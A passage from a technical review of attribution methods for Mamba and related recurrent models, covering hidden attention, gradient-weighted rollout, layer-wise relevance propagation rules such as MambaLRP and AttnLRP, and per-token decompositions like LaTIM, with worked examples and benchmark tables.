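Hidden attention differs from softmax attention in three ways that affect the methods above. Its weights can be negative, because $B_j$ and $C_i$ can have either sign. Its rows need not sum to one (in the example they sum to 1, 1.5 and 1.75). It also has a separate matrix for every channel, meaning every coordinate of the vectors in the recurrence. The smallest Vision Mamba model, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, has 384 channels per layer, while a transformer of similar size has three heads per layer. The model's 24 layers therefore have 9,216 matrices for each direction in which it reads the sequence.

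For rollout, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over all channels, add the identity matrix and multiply the results across layers. Vision Mamba processes the patches in both directions, so for that model they first add the matrices of the two directions. Averaging can hide large effects, because a token with a weight of +0.8 in one channel and −0.8 in another averages to zero. Softmax weights cannot cancel this way because they are never negative. Ali and colleagues also tried alternatives, including the maximum and the minimum over channels, and found that averaging did at least about as well as any of them overall.

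Rollout on Mamba does not correct the row sums. In a transformer this makes no difference, because the rows of $I+W$ always sum to two. In Mamba, the balance between the identity and the hidden weights depends on an arbitrary scale. With the identity added, the last row of the first example is (0.25, 0.5, 2), and the third token has 73% of the total. Multiplying $C$ by ten and dividing the linear layer that follows by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the row becomes (2.5, 5, 11) and the third token's share falls to 59%. Over several layers, such rescaling can also change the ranking of the tokens. Reversing the signs of both $C$ and the linear layer leaves the predictions unchanged too, but flips the sign of every hidden weight. Rollout on Mamba therefore lacks implementation invariance, which the gradient methods have.

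The gradient-weighted version, Mamba-Attribution, uses this matrix for each layer:

$$\tilde\beta = I+\bigl(\mathbb{E}_d[\nabla \hat y'_d]\odot\mathbb{E}_d[\tilde\alpha_d]\bigr)^+$$

Here $d$ runs over the channels and $\hat y'$ is the output of the Mamba block before its input is added. Ali and colleagues changed the transformer formula in two places. They replaced the relevance scores with the hidden attention, because it gave better results, and they took the gradient at the block's output instead of at the attention weights, so that it reflects the output gate. A later transformer method by Chefer and co-authors also combines gradients directly with attention maps, according to *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026).

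The second change makes the class-specific information coarser, because the gradient at the output has one value per position, whereas the gradient of an attention matrix has one per pair of positions. It also doesn't remove the arbitrary scale and sign of the hidden weights. If we reverse the signs of $C$ and of the next linear layer, the gradient at the output stays the same but the hidden weights change sign, so the formula keeps the entries that it previously set to zero. Multiplying each hidden weight by the gradient with respect to that weight would avoid this, since a weight ten times as large has a gradient one tenth as large.

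On a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, setting negative entries to zero improved the insertion test score from 0.756 to 0.915.

Full matrices are also slow to compute for long texts. A matrix has an entry for every pair of tokens, so the running time grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba itself avoids this growth. Ali and colleagues compute a single row faster by reusing products. In the last row of the example, each weight needs only one more multiplication by 0.5 than the weight to its right.

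### Results on images and text

Ali and colleagues compared Vision Mamba with a vision transformer on ImageNet photographs. They blacked out between 10% and 90% of each image, starting with either the most or the least relevant patches, and averaged the model's accuracy for each order. As in the deletion measure of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, a large gap between the two averages means a good explanation. They also used mean intersection over union to measure how well the highlighted area matched the object's outline, with 100% being a perfect match. "Raw attention" in the table is the average of all layers' matrices.

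| Method | Model | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Gap | Match with object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 | 36.9 |
| Raw attention | Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 | 45.1 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 | 47.9 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 |
| Gradient-weighted | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 | 60.6 |
| Gradient-weighted | Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 | 54.2 |

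Mamba's accuracy is mostly lower in both directions. Ali and colleagues suspect that the model is more sensitive to black patches, and they caution against using such numbers to call one architecture more explainable than the other. The gap removes part of this problem. By that measure rollout works equally well on both models. Gradient weighting widens the gap by ten points on the transformer and not at all on Mamba, so this part of the method did not carry over. (The paper's text states at one point that Mamba beats the transformer in matching objects with the gradient-weighted method, but its own table shows the opposite.)

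Matching the object's outline is weaker evidence than the blackout test because a classifier may recognize boats by the water around them. Agreement with human annotators is weaker evidence for the same reason. Mamba-Attribution matched outlines better than a relevance-propagation method that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues designed for Mamba, scoring 54.2 to 50.0, but relevance propagation did better in that group's own tests.

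For text, Ali and colleagues used ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and inserted the most relevant words first. Mamba-Attribution scored 0.915 on a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters and 0.918 on one with 2.8 billion. The transformer method scored 0.909 and 0.920 on Pythia models of similar size. These scores are hard to interpret because Ali and colleagues report no results for a random order or for a model-agnostic method on the same models.

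### Adding the convolution, the gate and normalization

The matrix $\tilde\alpha$ covers only the recurrence. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2025), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, extend it to the rest of the Mamba block:

$$H = W'\,\tilde\alpha\,Z\,M$$

The factors, read from right to left, follow the order of the computation. $M$ is the convolution in matrix form. $Z$ is a diagonal matrix containing the factor $\sigma(x)$ from the SiLU activation for each position. $W'$ is a diagonal matrix of the output gate's values. The formula leaves out the linear layers before and after, because they mix channels but not tokens.

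The convolution alone can change which token ranks first. Suppose it replaces each vector with half of itself plus half of the previous vector. Multiplying the last row (0.25, 0.5, 1) by $M$ gives (0.375, 0.75, 0.5). The second token now outranks the third because half of the second token's vector entered the recurrence at the third position.

The gate multiplies each row by one number per channel, so it cannot change the relative sizes of the weights within a channel's row. But that number differs between channels, so an average over channels that omits the gate fully counts channels that the gate has almost closed.

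In the blackout test, the larger matrix widened Mamba's gap considerably, and the new scores exceed the transformer's for all three methods:

| Method | Gap, transformer | Gap, recurrence only | Gap, whole block | Match, recurrence only | Match, whole block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 20.1 | 16.8 | 34.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Rollout | 22.9 | 23.1 | 37.2 | 51.5 | 58.5 |
| Gradient-weighted | 32.7 | 23.0 | 40.0 | 54.2 | 62.5 |

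The Mamba columns are the best evidence here, since they compare two explanations of the same kind of model on the same test. Zimerman and colleagues also removed one part at a time and measured how well the map matched the object. The score fell from 62.5 to 62.4 without the activation, to 55.8 without the gate and to 50.6 without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, so adding the gate and the activation without the convolution lowered the score. Part of the convolution's benefit may come from smoothing, which Zimerman and colleagues observe in the matrices. A smoother map covers an object more evenly whether or not the classifier used all of it. Repeating this comparison with the blackout test would show how much of the gain reflects what the classifier used.

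The gains on text were smaller. On ARC-Easy the insertion score rose from 0.915 to 0.934 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and from 0.918 to 0.939 for the larger one. When they removed the least relevant words first, the squared change in the output fell by 10% and 13%, which is an improvement. (The table's caption has both directions the wrong way round.)

They also used the scores to improve prompts by pointing out the important words in worked examples. On a sarcasm test, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 53.1% with the old scores and to 56.2% with the new ones. With the larger model, the two sets of scores performed almost equally on two of the three tasks.

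### RWKV, Griffin and newer layers

Zimerman and colleagues derive similar matrices for other recurrent models. RWKV, a recurrent language model, is closer to softmax attention than Mamba is. The core of its layer divides a sum of exponentially weighted inputs by the sum of the weights:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<t}e^{-(t-1-i)w+k_i}\,v_i+e^{u+k_t}\,v_t}{\sum_{i<t}e^{-(t-1-i)w+k_i}+e^{u+k_t}}$$

Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ come from the tokens, $w$ sets the decay, and $u$ adjusts the weight of the current token. With equal keys, $u=0$ and a decay of one half per step, three tokens get the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which are positive and sum to one. A gate then multiplies them all by a number between 0 and 1. Two of the three differences between hidden attention and softmax attention therefore largely disappear, leaving only the separate matrix for each channel. Zimerman and colleagues found that, on film reviews,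 their method worked about as well for RWKV as for Mamba and BERT.

Griffin alternates recurrent layers with short-range attention. It has a decay and a convolution like Mamba's, and the rows of its attention matrices don't sum to one. The paper shows pictures of these matrices but no blackout or deletion tests for Griffin.

In Mamba-2, channels form groups called heads that share the same decay, so the recurrence has one matrix per head, as in a transformer. Mamba-2 also rescales the result after the gate. Zimerman and colleagues represent this rescaling with another diagonal matrix, $N$, which gives $H=NW'\tilde\alpha ZM$. The formula treats $N$ as fixed, but $N$ depends on the size of the vectors for the current input, so deleting a word would change it. Ali and colleagues tested their simpler method on two small Mamba-2 models and got insertion scores of 0.872 and 0.885, again without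 comparing it with another method.

Gated DeltaNet, a newer form of linear attention, complicates the picture. Plain linear attention adds every token to a shared memory, where the entries interfere with each other. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes DeltaNet and its successors as answers to this problem. Before a gated DeltaNet layer writes a value under a key, it partly erases what the memory already holds under that key. One can still unroll the recurrence. With a retention gate $a$, a write gate $b$, keys $k$ and queries $q$, the weight of token $j$ on token $i$ is

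$$b_j\,k_j^{\top}\Bigl[\prod_{s=j+1}^{i}a_s\,(I-b_s\,k_sk_s^{\top})\Bigr]q_i$$

Each later token can now remove part of an earlier one, depending on how similar their keys are, and this can make the earlier token's weight negative. Suppose both gates are 1 and the first token's key is (1, 0), which is orthogonal to the query (0, 1). If the second token's key is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the first token gets a weight of −0.5. A method that sets negative weights to zero would discard this effect.

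*DeltaTrace* (2026) explains gated DeltaNet without building such a matrix. It passes scores back from the output through each memory update to the token's value and key and to the two gates, then on to the input embeddings. A token can therefore get positive or negative credit for erasing earlier content, which is not possible with hidden attention. To compute the scores, DeltaTrace compares the layer's activations for the actual input with those for a reference input. The two sets of activations give two ways to split the same change in output, and the method averages the two splits in a single backward pass.

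## Relevance propagation and the parts of Mamba that break it

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also passes scores back from the output to the input embeddings, but it needs no reference input. It takes one forward and one backward pass. Using it on Mamba requires rules for the parts that transformers lack.

### How relevance moves through a layer

In LRP, the score of a value inside the network is its relevance. The output starts with a relevance equal to its own value, such as the raw score of the predicted class. In a linear layer with outputs $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}$, the basic rule divides the relevance $R_j$ of each output among the inputs in proportion to their contributions:

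$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

(In practice, the denominator also includes a tiny constant that keeps it away from zero.) For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1 has the output 6 − 1 = 5. If its relevance is 10, the inputs get 12 and −2. These add up to 10, as relevance conservation requires of every layer.

For linear layers without offsets, this rule gives the same scores as Gradient × Input. In nonlinear layers, Gradient × Input can create or destroy relevance, so we can find the layers that need a special rule by checking where conservation fails.

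### The rules that transformers needed

LRP began with image-recognition networks in 2015, and researchers later extended it to recurrent networks and transformers. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), transformers required new rules for normalization and for multiplying attention weights by value vectors.

Normalization rescales a vector to a standard size. For example, scaling (3, 4) to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the model's output is the first entry, 0.6. Gradient × Input gives the two original entries attributions of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero instead of 0.6. The sum is zero for any vector, because scaling all its entries by the same positive factor leaves the output unchanged. The usual fix, the LN-rule, treats the vector's length, 5, as a constant in the backward pass. The entries then get 3/5 =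 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output.

In attention, both the weights and the value vectors depend on the input. CP-LRP, a method from 2022, treats the weights as constants, so all relevance goes to the values. Achtibat and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted to include the weights too. Their rule gives half of the relevance to the values and half to the weights. The weights' half then passes through the softmax to the attention scores $z_i$, with

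$$R_{z_i}=z_i\Bigl(R_{a_i}-a_i\sum_j R_{a_j}\Bigr)$$

and from there in equal parts to the queries and keys. This formula is Gradient × Input applied to the softmax.

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and one-dimensional values of 2 and −1. The attention output is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 1.5 and −0.25 to the two values. AttnLRP splits each amount equally between the value and its weight, so the weights receive 0.75 and −0.125, or 0.625 in total. The softmax rule passes only 0.31 of this to the scores, all of it to the first token's score. The rest belongs to the constant term of a Taylor expansion and reaches no token, so the rule doesn't conserve relevance in general.

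Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers and found it more faithful than existing alternatives. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encodings and therefore violate conservation. Mamba language models have no positional encodings, so this problem doesn't affect them.

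### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, make two criticisms of AttnLRP. One is that its rule for products, which splits relevance equally between two factors, lacks implementation invariance, because the scores depend on how a program groups the factors. Take $y=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4, so that $y=24$. If the program computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the inputs get scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they get 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each input 24 either way, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

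The same thing happened in a small linear-attention network trained to recognize handwritten digits. Without a softmax, one can multiply queries, keys and values in either order. AttnLRP's scores for the two orders had a correlation of only 0.79, although both orders compute the same function. This matters in practice for hybrid models, many of which contain linear-attention layers.

They also criticize the softmax rule. On BERT classifiers for film reviews, using single sentences from SST and whole reviews from IMDB, they measured how well each method's scores correlate with leave-one-out scores. They also ran two-way deletion tests, in which higher scores are better.

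| Method | Correlation, SST | Deletion, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Deletion, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does. When You and colleagues switched off the softmax rule in one layer at a time, the correlation with leave-one-out rose most around layers 6 and 10 of BERT's 12 layers. They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. On IMDB, however, the two methods agree with leave-one-out almost equally well.

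Leave-one-out is hard to accept as the standard because, in the deletion columns, its own ranking does slightly worse than both LRP methods on SST and less than half as well on IMDB. This is plausible for long reviews, where several words make the same point and removing any one of them changes little. A low correlation with leave-one-out may therefore reflect a weakness of leave-one-out. You and colleagues also divide each set of scores by its sum. If they did this literally, a negative sum would reverse the signs of all the scores, which could distort the correlations. The objection about grouping doesn't depend on any of this.

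Achtibat and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The closest to independent evidence is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which compared the methods on 60 failures of large language models on realistic benchmarks. With both LRP methods, changing the highest-scored tokens fixed every failure, after about 1.7 changed tokens for AttnLRP and 2.0 for CP-LRP. With the plain gradient, some failures remained. The choice between the two LRP methods made little difference in this test, which did not include leave-one-out.

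### Three repairs for Mamba

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues applied Gradient × Input to each part of the Mamba block and found three parts that violate conservation. Their method, MambaLRP, fixes all three by treating certain quantities as constants in the backward pass, which changes the gradients but not the model's outputs.

The simplest case is the SiLU activation, $y=x\,\sigma(x)$. The product rule of calculus gives

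$$x\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=y\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}+x^2\sigma'(x)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y}$$

where $f$ is the model's output. The first term on the right is the relevance of $y$, and the second is an error. At $x=1$, SiLU has an output of 0.731, but Gradient × Input gives 0.928. At $x=-2$, even the sign is wrong, with an output of −0.238 and a score of +0.182. If we treat $\sigma(x)$ as a constant, SiLU becomes a multiplication by a fixed number, and $x$ gets exactly the relevance of $y$.

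In the state update, $h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t$ and $y_t=C_th_t$, the parameters themselves depend on the input. The old state $h_{t-1}$ contributes to both the new state and the previous output, so conservation requires that $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ together have the same relevance as $h_t$ and $y_{t-1}$ together. Instead, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues find an extra term:

$$R(x_t)+R(h_{t-1})=R(h_t)+R(y_{t-1})+\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_t}\left(\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial x_t}x_t+\frac{\partial\theta_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}h_{t-1}\right)$$

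Here $\theta_t$ stands for $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_{t-1}$. (For this derivation they count the token as part of the state, which makes $C$ a function of the state without changing the output.) The repair treats all three parameters as constants:

$$h_t=[A_t]\,h_{t-1}+[B_t]\,x_t,\qquad y_t=[C_t]\,h_t$$

The brackets mark what is held constant. This makes the extra term zero, and the relevance of $h_t$ is split between the old state and the new token in proportion to their contributions.

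The simplified recurrence $h_t=(1-g_t)h_{t-1}+g_tx_t$ illustrates the repair's benefits and drawbacks. If the old state $h_{t-1}$ is 6, the new token $x_t$ is 1, and $g_t=\sigma(x_t)=0.731$, the new state is 1.61 + 0.73 = 2.34.

| Method | Old state | New token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.61 | −0.25 | 1.36 |
| With $g_t$ as a constant | 1.61 | 0.73 | 2.34 |

The repaired scores add up to the new state. But the state would have stayed at 6 without the token, so the token lowered it by 3.66. Gradient × Input at least gives the token a negative score, because its extra term accounts for how a larger $x_t$ would clear out more of the old state. The repair removes that term, which makes the token's score positive.

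Hidden attention also treats $A$, $B$ and $C$ as constants, so it too misses the input's influence through them. In effect, MambaLRP works with the same weights, but it uses them better than rollout or Mamba-Attribution because it multiplies each channel's weights by that channel's own inputs and gradients instead of averaging the weights over channels. Its scores therefore don't depend on the arbitrary scale and sign of the weights. The state update also avoids the grouping problem that You and colleagues found, since only the token and the old state receive relevance and none has to be split among the other factors.

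The output gate multiplies the result of the recurrence, $z_A$, by a second quantity, $z_B$. Ignoring offsets, both factors are proportional to the block's input after the other two repairs, so doubling the input quadruples the product, and Gradient × Input gives twice the correct total. For instance, if $z_A=2x$ and $z_B=3x$, the output at $x=1$ is 6, but the score is 12.

A factor of two would be harmless if it applied to every path through the network, because a ranking doesn't depend on scale. But each block adds its output to its input, so some of the relevance bypasses the gate. Relevance that passes through the gates of ten blocks grows by a factor of 1,024, while relevance that bypasses all ten does not grow at all. The repair treats half of the product as a constant:

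$$y=0.5\,z_Az_B+0.5\,[z_Az_B]$$

Each factor then gets half of the relevance, as in AttnLRP's rule for products.

The repairs take only a few lines of code using `.detach()`, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch that makes gradient calculations treat a quantity as a constant. After these changes and the LN-rule for normalization, ordinary Gradient × Input returns the MambaLRP scores. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested conservation on film-review sentences and photographs. They found that Gradient × Input without these changes violated it severely and that MambaLRP mostly restored it. They attribute the remaining difference to the offsets in linear and convolution layers, which absorb some relevance.

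### The benchmark

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on four text datasets: SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), Medical BIOS (biographies of people in five medical occupations), SNLI (pairs of sentences that agree, conflict or do neither) and Emotion (tweets labelled with one of six emotions). They also explained a small Vision Mamba model's classifications of ImageNet photographs. This makes 13 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows their two-way deletion measure (higher is better) for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and for Vision Mamba.

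| Method | SST-2 | Medical BIOS | SNLI | Emotion | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.106 | −0.014 | 0.002 | 0.000 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × Input | −0.106 | −0.634 | −0.039 | −0.409 | −0.018 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.383 | −2.300 | −0.687 | −1.852 | 0.209 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 1.065 | 0.218 | 2.010 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.431 | 1.076 | 0.371 | 1.483 | 2.427 |
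| Mamba-Attribution | 0.626 | 3.006 | 0.554 | 4.706 | 2.676 |
| LRP without Mamba rules | 0.961 | 3.456 | 0.656 | 5.199 | 2.548 |
| MambaLRP | 1.248 | 4.234 | 0.897 | 5.397 | 4.715 |

Here, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 noisy copies of the input. The first two SST-2 values are identical, and one may be a copying error, since a random order scored within 0.012 of zero on the other two model sizes.

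MambaLRP came first in all 13 combinations. LRP without Mamba rules, which had only the LN-rule and the basic rule for linear and convolution layers, beat Integrated Gradients in all 13 and every method except MambaLRP in nine. So transformer rules can run on Mamba and do better than most of the alternatives, even though they mishandle three parts of the block. MambaLRP's advantage over them varied widely. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, its score was 4% higher on Emotion and 30% higher on SST-2. Its score was 85% higher on ImageNet, and more than twice as high on SST-2 with the smallest model (1.978 against 0.877).

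Rezaei Jafari and colleagues blame noisy gradients for the strongly negative scores, but pure noise would produce scores near zero. Reversing a ranking reverses the sign of this measure, so SmoothGrad's −4.228 on Emotion with the largest model would become +4.228, almost as good as Integrated Gradients' 4.314. The gradients evidently contain information about which tokens matter, but often with the wrong sign. SmoothGrad scored +1.808 on the smallest model, so a gradient method's score on one Mamba model is weak evidence of how it will do on a larger one.

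MambaLRP is also fast. On the smallest model, it took 0.031 seconds with optimized GPU code to explain a prediction about a biography, compared with 0.034 seconds for Gradient × Input and 0.97 seconds for Integrated Gradients.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not compare MambaLRP with LIME or SHAP, so it remains unknown whether it ranks tokens better than a method that needs no access to the model's weights. SHAP would be a serious competitor, given its strong deletion scores on transformers. For text, the team wrote their own versions of rollout and Mamba-Attribution because no code was available. They also used the version of Mamba-Attribution that covers only the recurrence. The later version, which includes the convolution and the gate, did much better on images.

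All the models use the original Mamba architecture. MambaLRP needs gradients and stored activations, so it can't be used on most commercial models and takes more memory as texts get longer.

### Which repair matters

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also removed one rule at a time. The SST-2 column appears to come from the smallest model, because the full method's score matches the score for that model.

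| Rules | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| $z_B$ as a constant, instead of the gate rule | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| Without the state-update rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |
| None of the three | 0.877 | 2.548 |

The state update matters most by far. Without its rule, the other two repairs do more harm than good, since the score falls below that of LRP with none of the three. Someone who adapts LRP to a new architecture one part at a time could easily get worse results halfway through and give up on a repair that works. (On ImageNet, the last row also lacks a special rule for convolutions, but that rule adds only 0.03 to the full method.)

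The fourth row fits poorly with the theory behind MambaLRP. Treating $z_B$ as a constant conserves relevance just as well as halving the product does, yet it scores lower than leaving the doubling in place. Checking conservation helped Rezaei Jafari and colleagues find the faulty parts, but it isn't enough to choose between repairs. A correct total also can't explain the better rankings by itself. Multiplying all the Gradient × Input scores for a text by a single number can make them add up to the output, and if that number is positive, the ranking stays the same. The improvement must therefore come from how the rules distribute relevance within the network.

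### Finding a right answer with the wrong source

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used MambaLRP to check where a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model found a passkey hidden in up to 2,048 tokens of filler text. In one test, the passkey was 6300, and the text also contained the sentence "Pass the key to room 6300." The model completed the passkey correctly, but MambaLRP gave a high score to the room number, not to the statement of the passkey. An ordinary accuracy test would count this answer as a success. Deleting the sentence about the room would have shown whether the model depended on it, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report doing so.

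They also looked for gender bias in the biography classifiers. Among the five highest-scored tokens for the class "nurse", 5.8% were gendered words in the smallest Mamba model, 4.2% in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 24% in GPT-2. They took the GPT-2 figure from earlier research, so part of the difference could be due to the attribution method rather than the models. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues have since used MambaLRP to compare Vision Mamba's scores with human eye movements in *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026).

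### Mamba-2, hybrids and other gated models

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues expect their rules to suit other models with similar components, such as Mamba-2 and RWKV, but they didn't test this. Nobody else seems to have published a deletion test of the rules on Mamba-2 or a hybrid language model.

The half-and-half rule for gates has the strongest support outside Mamba, because many transformers have multiplicative gates in their feed-forward layers. *RelP* (2025), which uses relevance propagation to find the internal components responsible for a model's behaviour, applies the rule to Qwen2 and Gemma 2 but not to GPT-2 and Pythia, which have no such gates.

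For Mamba-2, the repair is easy to write down. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (2025) gives the update as

$$h_i=\gamma_i\,h_{i-1}+v_ik_i^\top,\qquad o_i=h_iq_i$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the decay. The equivalent of MambaLRP's rule would treat $\gamma_i$, $k_i$ and $q_i$ as constants and pass relevance only to $v_i$ and the old state. The extra normalization after Mamba-2's gate would need the LN-rule.

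Gated DeltaNet would be a harder case. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) describes the factor that multiplies its old state as containing two gates and a key that all depend on the current token. Treating all three as constants would conserve relevance, but tokens would then get no credit for erasing earlier content, which DeltaTrace can give them.

Applying relevance propagation to a hybrid model requires choosing rules for both its attention and Mamba layers. AttnLRP gives tokens credit for attracting attention, but MambaLRP gives them none for changing what the state keeps. Using both on Nemotron-H would therefore credit tokens for directing the flow of information in its four attention layers but not in its 24 Mamba-2 layers. CP-LRP would be more consistent with MambaLRP, because it also treats the weights between tokens as constants.

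Writing rules for each new architecture is also a practical problem. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) reports that the AttnLRP software library needs a modified copy of every model it supports, and that all of these models are transformers. The paper's alternative, DynamicLRP, assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, so one set of 47 rules covers many architectures. It matched AttnLRP in a deletion test on vision transformers.

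For the smallest Mamba model, DynamicLRP has rules for 3,397 of the 3,421 operations. The other 24 are all of one type, which splits a vector into parts. The model has 24 blocks, so each probably contains one of these operations, and the gap could interrupt the flow of relevance throughout the network. Lee and Millan Arias expect the gap to be easy to close, but they report no deletion test on Mamba. Rules for every operation also wouldn't settle how to treat the state update. At the level of basic operations, $A_th_{t-1}$ is just a product of two quantities that depend on the input. The choice that mattered most in MambaLRP was to send relevance only to the state, and nothing in the product indicates that choice.

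## Splitting a Mamba layer's output into contributions of single tokens

Relevance propagation traces the model's output score back through the whole network. Another approach splits the vector that a single layer produces at each position into parts that come from different tokens. This split is exact for a transformer's attention layers. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) extends it to Mamba, where an activation function complicates the split. In one of the paper's tests, MambaLRP ranked cells worse than chance, although it had scored best in its own developers' benchmark.

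### One vector per token in a transformer

Attention output is a weighted sum of vectors, so the terms of the sum already are the tokens' contributions:

$$y_i=\sum_j T_i(x_j),\qquad T_i(x_j)=\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,W^h x_j$$

Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ at position $i$, and $W^h$ combines two of the head's learned matrices. The vector $x_i$, which bypasses attention, is added to token $i$'s own term. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) shows that the split can also include layer normalization, because dividing the whole sum by one number is the same as dividing each term by it. Apart from constant offsets, which don't come from any token, the per-token vectors add up exactly to the output of the attention block.

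Kobayashi and colleagues score each contribution by the length of its vector. By this measure, BERT mixes tokens far less than its attention weights suggest. Other tokens account for 97% of what reaches a position when only the weights are counted, 49% under attention rollout, which assigns half of the total to the bypass, and 19% when measured with the vectors for the whole block.

Length ignores direction, however. Suppose the output at some position is (4, 0), the sum of three vectors:

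| Token | Vector | Length | ALTI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | (3, 0) | 3.0 | 1 |
| film | (0, 4) | 4.0 | 0 |
| a | (1, −4) | 4.1 | 0 |

"Superb" supplies three quarters of the output but has the shortest vector, because the other two largely cancel. The last column uses ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) introduced in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*. It scores a token by how close its vector lies to the output:

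$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\bigr)}{\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\bigr)}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For "superb" the numerator is 4 − 1 = 3. For "film" it would be 4 − 8, which is negative, so it is set to zero. The word "film" still affects the output, which would be (4, −4) without its vector.

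Like rollout, ALTI multiplies the resulting matrices across layers to get the contributions of the input tokens. In a deletion test by Ferrando and colleagues with BERT on film-review sentences, ALTI scored 0.317, Integrated Gradients 0.223 and rollout 0.074 (higher is better). To isolate the choice of measure, they also compared vector length, which scored 0.134, with a version of ALTI that uses the same kind of distance, which scored 0.300.

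ALTI leaves out the final classifier, so it returns the same scores for every class. A 2023 successor, ALTI-Logit, measures how much each vector raises the raw score of the predicted word and adds these amounts over all layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) raises the broader objection that scores derived from attention cover only one part of a transformer layer, and that the other parts can change the mixture considerably. The splits above, for example, leave out the feed-forward network. The objection is weaker for Mamba, which merges the counterparts of attention and the feed-forward network into one block, so splitting that block covers the whole layer.

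### The activation after the convolution

Most of a Mamba block splits easily into contributions of single tokens. The recurrence can be written as a weighted sum over positions, called hidden attention, and the output gate and final linear layer act on each term separately. The steps before the recurrence are harder to split. The convolution adds up pieces from several neighbouring tokens, and the SiLU activation then acts on the total. Because SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs, one cannot tell directly how much of the result belongs to each neighbour.

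LaTIM, the method of Pitorro and Treviso, applies SiLU to each token's piece separately and accepts the error. The contribution of token $j$ to position $i$ is then

$$T_i(x_j)=W\Bigl(G_i\odot\sum_{m}\tilde\alpha_{im}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(u_{mj})\Bigr)$$

where $u_{mj}$ is the piece of the convolution's output at position $m$ that comes from token $j$, $\tilde\alpha_{im}$ are the hidden attention weights, $G_i$ is the output gate and $W$ the final linear layer. The sum is needed because the convolution spreads each token over its own position and the next few. For Mamba-2, which normalizes the result after the gate, LaTIM treats the normalization as a fixed scaling, as Kobayashi and colleagues do for transformers. Vector length, ALTI or ALTI-Logit then turns each vector into a score. Pitorro and Treviso also tried approximating SiLU with polynomials, but applying SiLU itself to the pieces gave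 the smallest error in every layer.

The error can still be large when two pieces pull in opposite directions. The table shows one channel in which two tokens contribute to the convolution's output:

| Pieces from two tokens | SiLU of their sum | SiLU of each piece | Fixed sigmoid factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.76 | 0.73 + 0.73 = 1.46 | 0.88 + 0.88 = 1.76 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.00 | 1.76 − 0.24 = 1.52 | 1.00 − 1.00 = 0.00 |

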